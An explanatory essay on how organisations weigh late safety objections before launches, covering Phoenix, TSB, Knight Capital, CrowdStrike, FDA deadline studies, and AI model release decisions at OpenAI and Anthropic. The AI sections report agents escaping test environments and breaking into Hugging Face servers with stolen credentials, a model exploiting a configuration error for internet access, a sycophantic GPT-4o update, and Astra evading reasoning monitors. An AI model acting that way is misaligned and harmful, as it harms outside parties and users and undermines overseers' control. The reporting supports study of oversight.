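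Going back to the old system was difficult because it depended as much on its advisers as on its software. The advisers knew how to handle promotions, leave and overtime under dozens of different agreements, and most of them had retired or found other jobs. Even if the government had kept the old computers running, it would not have had enough people to operate them.

The job cuts had also made it harder to postpone the launch. The centre in Miramichi was already struggling to keep up before Phoenix arrived, so every month of waiting added to its backlog. The cuts gave the government a stronger reason to launch, but also a stronger reason to wait, because it would have nothing to fall back on if Phoenix failed. People in a meeting will notice the backlog more easily than the risk of failure, because the backlog already exists and the failure may never happen.

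If the government had kept the advisers and delayed the launch for six months, it would have given up roughly $35 million in savings, far less than the $540 million or so that it expected in 2017 to spend on fixing Phoenix. By the rule for when to wait, the delay would have been worthwhile if it cut the chance of failure by more than about 7 percentage points, without counting the harm to employees. Six months might not have been long enough to fix the system, but a failed launch would have done much less damage with the advisers still in place.

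### When a launch can be undone

Software can safely launch early under some conditions. The company in the earlier example had a limit of 1% because a delay cost 2 and a failure cost 200. If it could spot a failure within minutes and switch back to the old version, so that the failure cost only 5, the limit would rise to 40% and launching to see what happens would be reasonable. If users suffered 50 worth of harm before the switch, the limit would fall to 4%.

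Many everyday changes to websites are of the first kind. The old version still runs on other machines, both versions can read the same data, and engineers can see at once if pages stop loading. They can also release the change to a few people first. If a fault had locked out one customer in 1,000, moving 5,000 of TSB's customers first would have locked out about five people and probably revealed the fault. Moving all 5.2 million would have locked out about 5,200.

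A small trial is less useful for testing whether a system can handle many users. Some TSB staff had used the new system for their own banking for months before the main move. To find faults that depend on the number of users, a company has to add customers in steps, watch for signs of strain and be willing to stop. Phoenix was introduced in two steps, but the government went ahead with the second before solving the problems from the first.

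Switching back to old software can itself go wrong. In August 2012 Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, installed new software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, where old code began sending millions of unwanted orders. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the firm's system had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. During the emergency, engineers tried for the first time to switch back by removing the new software from the other seven servers, but this started the old code on those too. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

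After a data migration, returning to the old system gets harder with every hour that customers use the new one. Suppose a bank copies an account containing £1,000 to a new system on Saturday. On Monday the customer receives £200 and pays a £50 bill, and only the new system records it. If the bank goes back to the old system on Tuesday, the account will show £1,000 when it should show £1,150. To correct this, the bank needs software that copies the new transactions back to the old system, and it has to build and test that software before the launch. Any payments the new system recorded wrongly will be copied back too. The practical go/no-go point is therefore when customers start using the new system, because until then the bank can still discard the copy.

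A repair also has to reach the people who need it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update and withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Many could not stay running long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights in the meantime.

Fixing the software can't repair some of the harm it has caused. Phoenix's engineers could correct the next pay run, but they couldn't undo the interest on a missed mortgage payment or months of worry about money. In 2020, four years after managers had decided that the system was ready, the government agreed to pay many of the employees up to $2,500 each in compensation.

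## Are drugs approved just before a deadline less safe?

Accident inquiries seldom look at objections to launches that went well, so it is hard to learn from cases like Challenger and Phoenix how often late objections are right or how much danger a deadline adds.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 launches go ahead over a late objection, and that 2% of those fail, compared with 1% of the other 700. Six launches will then fail after an objection and seven without one. An investigator who studies only the 13 failures will find an overruled objection in almost half of them, and may conclude that managers should have known better, without seeing the 294 launches that succeeded after an objection. The objections were informative, because launches that drew one were twice as likely to fail, but the investigator can't calculate this without counting the successes.

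Investigators also tend to show hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem more predictable once it is known. Statistics on drug approvals reduce both problems. The FDA approves dozens of new drugs a year, and public records give the date of each approval and any serious safety action that followed. Researchers can compare rushed and unrushed decisions, including the many that caused no trouble.

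### A clock for every drug

For decades, critics complained that the FDA took too long to approve drugs. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which charges drug companies fees that the FDA uses to hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to decide on 90% of applications by a target date. The target was six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months for standard ones. A 1997 law cut the standard target to ten months in stages.

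The fee programme expires every five years unless Congress renews it. Under the bargain described in *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007), Congress would not renew it if the FDA missed its targets. By 2008 the fees paid for about half of the $680 million the agency spent on reviewing new drugs. Reviewers therefore had a reason to care about the deadline, even though they had no stake in the drug's sales.

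The FDA misses its target for a standard drug if it approves the drug even one day after the end of the tenth month. It then has much less reason to hurry, so Carpenter and his co-authors expected approvals to pile up just before the deadline and thin out after it.

The FDA can meet the deadline by sending the application back instead of approving it. But sending it back brings immediate complaints from the company and perhaps from patients, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear.

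### The first study and the FDA's reply

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, published the first results with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They counted how many of 313 drugs approved between 1993 and 2004 the makers later withdrew for safety reasons or had to sell with a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, 14 of the 97 drugs approved in the two months before a deadline (14%) had one of these problems, compared with seven of the other 216 (3%).

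The odds of a later black-box warning were 4.4 times as high for drugs approved near the deadline. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 20.5, so the data were compatible with either a very small difference or a very large one.

The FDA said it could not reproduce the figures. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, the agency's deputy director for drugs, said the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In Carpenter's data, fewer than a third were approved in the last two months before the deadline. One possible reason for the difference is that Carpenter's team measured time from a company's first application. If the FDA sends an application back and the company resubmits it, the FDA sets a new target date. Carpenter's team could therefore have counted a drug approved in month 20 as well past its deadline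 even though it met the FDA's new date.

Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation at the FDA, denied that the deadlines affected safety. "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready," she said. Earlier that year, the agency had told managers they could miss a deadline if necessary. That permission came after the period Carpenter had studied, so it is weak evidence of how reviewers behaved then.

Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, and two colleagues sent the journal a letter with the agency's objections. Carpenter replied in July with corrected figures and posted his raw data online. He admitted that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports the new result as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, compared with 5% of 226 others.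 The risk was about three times as high near a deadline, down from more than four times before the correction.

Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few errors could change the result. If three of the 13 had actually been approved at some other time, the rates would be 12% and 6%, and the difference would no longer be statistically significant by the usual standard. This was a serious weakness because two databases disagreed about dates and warnings.

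### Did approvals move with the deadline?

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues returned to the subject with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). They first studied the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that a drug still waiting would be approved that month.

Once the six-month deadline applied, a priority drug's chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before 1992 there was no such peak. For standard drugs, the chance rose sharply in month 12 while the deadline was 12 months, and in month 10 after the deadline changed to 10. The deadline probably caused the peak, since the peak moved when the deadline did.

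The safety results are less certain. The team compared 337 drugs approved after 1992, allowing for the disease, the year, priority status, the number of existing drugs for the disease and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. They also had more safety alerts. If 5% of other drugs later got a black-box warning, 3.3 times the odds would mean that about 15% of drugs approved near a deadline got one.

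The published standard errors again imply wide intervals, roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. Carpenter and colleagues also matched drugs approved near a deadline with similar ones approved at other times, and got broadly similar results. Matching can only account for measured differences, though, and they acknowledge that other differences could explain the link.

### What reviewers do in the last weeks

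An extra two months would rarely give a company time for another large trial, but Carpenter and colleagues suggest that they could still make a drug safer because of the work the FDA leaves until last. Near the end of a review, its staff settle the wording of the label, which tells doctors the dose, the dangers and who should not take the drug. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about having too little time to debate applications. The inspectors thought that deadlines encouraged a "rush to finalize drug labels". A drug worth approving might then reach doctors without a warning it needed.

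The FDA can also ask an advisory committee of outside experts to discuss a drug in public. These meetings are one of the best chances for someone with a late objection to be heard by people who did not work on the review. In a sample of 26 such meetings in 2008, the experts discussed the label at every one, and the discussion was cursory at only two.

Among drugs approved between 1986 and 2006, those subject to deadlines were significantly less likely to go to a committee before approval. Drugs approved close to a deadline also seemed less likely to do so than drugs approved at other times, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. Carpenter and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

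Fewer committee meetings do not necessarily mean worse decisions. The FDA may skip the committee when a drug looks straightforward. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* summarises studies showing that when the FDA disagrees with its advisers, it is usually more cautious than they are. But drugs approved near a deadline later had more safety problems, which would be odd if they had skipped the committee because they were easy cases.

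### Were these drugs simply harder to judge?

A drug with puzzling trial results takes longer to review, so it is more likely to be approved just before the deadline. It may also be more dangerous. Drugs approved just before a deadline could therefore have more safety problems even if no reviewer was careless.

If review length fully explained why drugs approved just before a deadline have worse safety records, drugs approved just after it should do at least as badly, because their reviews took even longer. Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline had substantially different safety records from those approved afterwards, and from those approved very early, which counts against review length as the full explanation. However, the FDA may have sent back the most worrying applications, and the companies may have fixed the problems before resubmitting them.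 The extra work would then have made the later approvals safer. That would support giving reviewers more time, but would not show that the deadline had made them careless.

Data on rejected drugs would help to show whether reviewers became more willing to approve a doubtful drug as the deadline approached, or merely made all their decisions then, approvals and rejections alike. The 2012 study left rejected drugs out because the FDA did not make consistent data on them available.

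FDA economists continued to dispute the findings. In *Time Enough for Safety*, a comment on the 2012 study, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote that the study contained clear errors and omitted obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected the data and accounted for those explanations, the link between deadlines and safety was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

Schick, Miller and colleagues at the FDA (2017) then used the agency's internal database for a broader study, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*. It followed 219 drugs submitted from November 1997 onwards and on sale before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 11 had been withdrawn for safety reasons and 30 had received new black-box warnings. Neither outcome was linked to how close to the target date the FDA had approved the drug.

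Two other factors did predict later warnings. Drugs approved with a black-box warning were 3.9 times as likely to get a later one as drugs approved without, and priority drugs were 3.5 times as likely to get one as standard drugs. This gives some support to the idea that riskier drugs explain the pattern. Mezher (2017) notes in *FDA Officials* that doctors accept more risk from priority drugs because these drugs treat more serious conditions. In 2012, Carpenter and colleagues had allowed for priority status but not for a warning at approval.

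The FDA has an interest in finding that its deadlines do no harm. It also has the best records of its target dates, and a handful of dates can change the answer. But its study was small too. If half of the 219 drugs were approved near a deadline, and this doubled their risk of a later warning from 10% to 20%, a study of that size would still miss the difference nearly half the time. The FDA's results make a sixfold or sevenfold effect hard to believe, but the study could easily have missed a smaller one.

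It may be getting harder to tell whether drugs approved just before a deadline are less safe. The FDA met nearly all its deadlines in 2025, according to an Endpoints News analysis cited in The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*. If almost every drug is approved close to its target date, researchers have few drugs approved at other times to compare them with.

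### The December rush

Year-end approvals are a useful comparison because no law requires the FDA to finish its work by Christmas, and a drug's target date can fall in any month. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers 3,312 American applications approved since 1980 and 4,871 approvals in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year.

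Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month and before some holidays. Only the United States had a surge in the week before Thanksgiving, while China, Japan and South Korea had one before the Lunar New Year that did not occur in the United States or Europe. The FDA's financial year ends in September, so an annual budget target would not explain its December rush. Cohen and colleagues think that reviewers want to finish outstanding work before a break or a new year.

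The habit seems to have lasted. Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Novel Approvals Peak Near Year-End, Analysis Of Last Decade Suggests* lists August, November and December as the busiest months for novel approvals between 2014 and 2023. In 2025 the FDA's main drug centre approved seven of its 46 novel drugs, again 15%, in December (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*).

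Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved in other months of the same year. This difference was borderline statistically significant in the American data and clearer in the European data. Drugs approved at the end of a month also had more reports, as did American drugs approved just before Thanksgiving. When an unusually large share of a year's approvals fell in December, each of that month's drugs tended to have more reports, as would be expected if reviewers had less time for each one.

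A widely used drug will generate more reports than a rarely used one even if both are equally safe. Cohen and colleagues therefore allowed for the size of the American market, and the December difference remained. They also checked whether regulators left their hardest cases until the end of the year. Drugs approved in December were no more likely to have a new chemical structure or a new biological target, and their reviews had not been unusually long.

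Companies might also time their applications to get a hurried review. A company that wanted a December decision would submit a standard drug in February or a priority drug in June. Cohen and colleagues worked out when the decision on each American drug was due, and found that drugs with decisions due in December had no more adverse effects than others.

That result rules out one explanation, but it also casts some doubt on their own. A drug due in December is presumably more likely to be approved in December, so if the rush made drugs less safe, the drugs due then should have had at least slightly more adverse effects. Many drugs miss their expected month, which may have made the effect too small to detect. But it is also possible that December's approvals differ from the rest in some way nobody has measured.

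Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. For the lower figure, they start with 77 drugs approved each December in the United States and Europe, with an average of 1,200 adverse-effect reports each. A 20% increase adds about 18,500 reports, and in the American data 7.6% of reports involve a death. This assumes that the drugs caused all of those deaths, although the reports are only of suspected effects, and that the rush caused the whole 20% increase. Many adverse effects also go unreported, which would raise the true figure. The estimate is best read as a reason to investigate further rather than as a count of deaths.

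Sara Koblitz, a lawyer who specialises in FDA regulation, objected that an earlier draft counted black-box warnings as failures, when the FDA often approves a drug with such a warning after deciding that the benefits outweigh the danger (*Everyone's a Critic*, 2020). This is a fair criticism of the draft, but it does not apply to Carpenter's studies, which counted only warnings added after approval. Koblitz also pointed out that several layers of officials approve each drug, so they may have settled the safety questions long before December. That would limit the effect of a December rush, though the rush could still affect work left until the end, such as the label.

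### A deadline without a warehouse

None of these researchers recorded how much of a drug its maker had already produced, so their results can't show whether finished stock makes a regulator more lenient, as some people feared when companies made medicines before approval. The effects of stock and deadlines would also be hard to separate, because a company knows the deadline in advance and can build up stock in time for it.

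Researchers would need production records to separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of finished stock. They could then compare drugs approved equally close to their deadlines, some with millions of doses waiting and some with none. Companies treat these records as confidential, but Lilly's published accounts suggest that a rough comparison might be possible for firms that report stock built before a launch.

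FDA reviewers have no stock to sell and no commercial stake in a drug, unlike Thiokol's managers, who had a customer to please, and Boeing's, who had aircraft to sell. Sunk production costs are therefore unlikely to explain a rush before a deadline. If the deadline does make approvals less safe, a date and a performance target can weaken a safety review even when the reviewers have invested nothing in the product.

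Pharmaceutical Technology asked Lauren Cohen why reviewers in a hurry would approve drugs instead of rejecting them. She said the FDA can show Congress how many drugs it approved, but not how many deaths it prevented by refusing one. A safety manager who delays a launch likewise cannot show that the delay prevented an accident.

### The value of a faster decision

Deadlines may be worth having even if they cause some safety problems. The median time to approve a drug fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months within two years of the fee law, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians. Patients can also die during a year's wait for an effective drug, and those deaths do not appear in any database of adverse effects.

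Suppose the FDA held 100 drugs for two more months, and that this cut the share with a serious safety problem from 15% to 5%, the whole difference in Carpenter's corrected figures. The delays would total 200 months, and ten fewer drugs would have a serious problem. The delay would be worthwhile if an average problem did more harm than an average drug does good in 20 months. The harm might well be less than that if the problem was a late warning on a useful drug, but it could easily be more if millions of people took a dangerous drug.

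The answer also depends on the drug. *Special FDA designations for drug development* summarises research that found a median benefit of 0.175 years of healthy life per patient for priority drugs and 0.007 years, or about two and a half days, for standard ones. Patients would therefore usually lose far more from a two-month delay to a priority drug, even though such drugs are also more likely to need a new warning later.

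Cohen and colleagues accept that regulators may be too cautious in general, in which case a hasty review could do more good than harm. But a regulator that wanted to be less cautious would have no reason to relax its standards only for the drugs it finished reviewing in December.

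## What happens to late objections at AI companies?

The people who make the final decision on releasing an AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, usually work for the company that built it, unlike the FDA's reviewers. No American law requires the company to get a government agency's approval before release, although the government stepped in over several models in June 2026.

### What a company has committed before a release

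By the time a model is ready, its developer has already paid to train it on thousands of chips, and that money is a sunk cost. The developer has usually also signed contracts that commit it to future payments for computing power. If it owes those payments whether or not it releases the model, they matter no more to the release decision than money it has already spent.

OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $12.3 billion, according to investors' figures reported by Liu (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It therefore spent about $19 billion that quarter, or more than $200 million a day. Delaying a launch would cost OpenAI only what the new model would have added to its earnings, because it would have spent nearly all of that money anyway and its older models kept earning. Someone arguing for a launch could still present the full $200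 million as the cost of each day's delay.

If a new model would raise OpenAI's sales by 5%, a two-week delay would cost about $50 million. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a risk as severe if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. If the delay would remove the risk, it is worth the money when the chance of a $1 billion loss is above 5%. OpenAI has also planned for catastrophes costing hundreds of billions of dollars, according to a 2024 Washington Post article reprinted by the Sun Journal. For a $200 billion loss, the break-even probability falls to 1 in 4,000. OpenAI could hardly pay for damage on that scale, so the break-even probability for its own finances is much higher.

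The 5% is a guess, and the cost of delay may be larger because models age quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and followed it with GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks later. Delaying GPT-6 Astra by another month would have used up more than a third of its time as the company's newest model. Customers who move to a rival during a delay may also not come back.

Investors add to the pressure. OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% in that quarter, but Liu reports that some shareholders were disappointed because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was growing much faster. Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was more than $11.5 billion. If a delay makes it harder to raise money, it hurts a company losing $12 billion a quarter. But an AI company usually picks its own launch date and can keep it secret until the last moment, so it should be able to move the date more easily than NASA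 or Boeing could.

### A week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply new rules for testing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Before the tests began, OpenAI invited employees to a party to celebrate the launch. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that safety staff had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet the launch date, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

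A representative of the testing team, also speaking anonymously, gave a more favorable account. He said one week was enough to complete the tests, though he admitted the timing was "squeezed". He had foreseen the problem in April and agreed a fallback plan with the company's leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held rehearsals and booked human evaluators in several cities so that it could start as soon as the model arrived.

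OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. More than 70 outside experts also helped assess the model's risks, according to OpenAI (2024).

The fallback plan was a good idea because, if the tests had gone badly, OpenAI would have lost the latest improvements but kept its launch date. The plan was no help against faults that take longer than a week to find, however, and the team had to warn the internal group reviewing the test results that it would have little time to study them.

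The article documents haste, but it does not report that a test of GPT-4o found a danger or that managers overruled anyone who had found one. The employees who complained expected the model to pass. The party is weaker evidence than it sounds because the company could have cancelled it, though testers may have taken the invitation as a sign of the result their managers expected.

OpenAI postponed GPT-4 Omni's voice feature for more safety tests, although confusing announcements had led many users to expect it immediately, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. Later in May, the company said it would need to allow more time for safety testing before major launches.

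### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt off

The clearest documented case of OpenAI overruling its own staff came a year later, and OpenAI described it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

During training, a model learns to produce more of the kinds of answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the new score and other changes together weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

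Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who had been given the new version seemed to like it. But some expert testers, who try each model by hand, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style but didn't name flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. The company considered withholding the update based only on the testers' impressions, but decided to launch.

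OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company later wrote that its decision to launch was "the wrong call".

The testers were in a similar position to Boisjoly, who couldn't put a number on his worry about the O-rings. But managers at OpenAI had figures that seemed to contradict the objection. A flattering model will do well in a trial that asks users what they like. Suppose the testers' comments suggested a 20% chance that the update was too flattering, and that a flattering update would pass the trial 95% of the time and a sound one 80%. A pass should then have raised the chance that the update was too flattering slightly, to 23%, but OpenAI took it as a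 reason to dismiss the testers.

OpenAI's account does not suggest that a deadline, a contract or past spending influenced the decision. Managers seem to have trusted measurements over impressions, and they may have worried less because they could withdraw the update quickly. But restoring the old version did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, consider letting volunteers try some updates early, and publish each update's known limitations. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. This last change matters most for late objections, because testers no longer need numerical evidence for their concerns to be taken seriously.

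### Who can stop a release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms. The framework also lets the leaders decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster".

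OpenAI's board of directors can reverse a decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025). But the directors can use these powers only if they hear about an objection in time. NASA's shuttle managers could have stopped Challenger's launch, but nobody told them what Thiokol's engineers thought.

Like the manager of NASA's Moon rocket, OpenAI's chief executive is responsible for both safety and the schedule. The advisory group is less independent than NASA's engineering authority, whose staff are paid and appraised from outside the project. Employees can follow up a warning by reporting suspected breaches of the framework or by asking for a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendations.

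The rules are better on the burden of proof. A model whose dangerous capabilities are rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI has treated models as having reached a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. Someone who raises a doubt about a model's capabilities therefore doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous, whereas Thiokol's engineers thought they had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

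Competition weakens these rules somewhat. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but it has to say so publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rolled back its promise to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe.

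That argument may be correct for any one company, but if every company accepts it, they may all release models that none of them would have released alone.

### Models in use before their release

The heater company's stock was fairly harmless in the warehouse, but an AI model can do damage before anyone decides whether to release it, because its developer tests it and employees use it for their work.

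In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a closed environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for information that would help them complete a task. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced model that OpenAI had not released, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). A safety review just before the second model's release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

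In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI has since described three stages: researchers run a model in isolation, then employees use it, and then the company releases it to the public. A model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). During the employee stage, the model can have access to the internet and the company's own systems.

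Internal use of a model can improve the final release decision, because OpenAI reviews the resulting alerts before releasing the model to everyone. However, employees who have relied on a model for weeks may come to see its release as a formality. Nobody seems to have studied whether they do, but people in other industries confuse readiness with safety.

Internal use also limits what a delay can achieve. Suppose that over the next month a model has a 2% chance of causing serious harm through internal use, and that a public release would add another 3%. Postponing the release removes only the 3%. To remove the 2% as well, an objector would have to ask the company to stop its own staff from using the model, which may slow its research.

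EconoTimes reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments, and asked a court to order safeguards.

### Did OpenAI really pause its training?

OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in. On 18 August 2026 ABC News wrote that the company "would pause" some training, but the OpenAI statement behind that report, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), described a two-week pause that had already taken place. The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results.

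A separate, larger training run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August after introducing new safety and security requirements, according to its 1 September post about Astra.

Both pauses are well documented, but the evidence comes from OpenAI, so the public has to take the motive largely on trust. Liu reported that some people online doubted the company's reasons, because outsiders can't tell a pause for safety from a training run that has gone badly. OpenAI gave specific details, including what it had paused and changed, and said that the extra security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Its new monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

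Astra had caused a separate alarm on 7 August. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security standards and told the White House it planned to delay the release. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber concerns.

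OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks later, so the delay was short compared with delays to aircraft or medicines. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said meeting the safety and alignment standards had taken "some extra time", quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*.

In another pause that autumn, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after its monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. It also held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

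The warning in that case came from software, which avoids the mum effect because it has no career to protect. The software can't make managers act, but OpenAI has a rule that should help. When its monitors raise a highest-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

### Releasing a model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI released Astra with a safety problem it had acknowledged but not solved. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use software to check this text for signs of misbehaviour. Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests where OpenAI told it to evade these checks. The company called the decline serious when it released the model, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

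OpenAI had arguments for going ahead. Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks. OpenAI also said in its safety overview that the findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall.

OpenAI at least made this decision openly. It published the weakness, so customers and critics could judge it for themselves, whereas Boeing never gave the FAA its test pilot's finding about MCAS. No public evidence shows that the Safety Advisory Group, or anyone else with a formal role, recommended holding Astra back because of the weakness and was overruled.

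This weakness may also cause harm later, in decisions about other models. If monitoring gets less reliable with each new model, the company will have a poorer estimate of the risk each time it makes a go/no-go decision.

### Publishing a model's weights

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o because the company controlled the computers the model ran on. Some companies instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then download the model, run it privately and try to remove its safeguards. If somebody finds a dangerous fault after the release, the company can publish a better version, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

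In July 2025, a week before OpenAI was due to publish the weights of a model, Sam Altman postponed the launch indefinitely for more safety tests. OpenAI had already delayed the launch from earlier in the summer. Altman said "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. The company published its open models that August, after a delay of less than a month.

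A late objection should count for more before a company publishes a model's weights, even if the model is no more dangerous than one that stays on the company's computers, because the company can't undo a failure. OpenAI's framework partly reflects this difference. Publishing the weights of an existing model counts as a significant change and can require a new review if the old one no longer applies.

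### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate independently.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not publish the details.

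The three dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang said the company accused her of getting into an executive's email. She said it had given her access for recruiting work, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in their joint letter, the three also denied leaking to the press concerns about monitoring Astra.

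Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company with valuable secrets needs rules about who sees them, and safety staff can break those rules, but the company could also enforce them selectively against people it finds inconvenient. Neither side has described a launch that the three opposed and managers approved, so this is not a known case of an overruled late objection.

The dismissals could still discourage later objections. The three dismissed employees said in their letter that colleagues had become afraid to speak. Employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, so some may keep quiet even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

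### Staff doubts about unreleased models

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

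OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security work. Its spokesperson also said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

These fears are about decisions the companies have not yet made. The sources are anonymous, and we can't tell from their number what share of employees agree with them. Mills does not report any case of executives releasing one of these models over a specific objection. The employees are speaking up at a good time, before the companies have announced launch dates or promised the models to customers.

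Some people inside and outside the companies suggest keeping the strongest models for internal use. A company could then sell the results of the models' work, in science for example, without giving customers full access. Unreleased models are already useful in this way.

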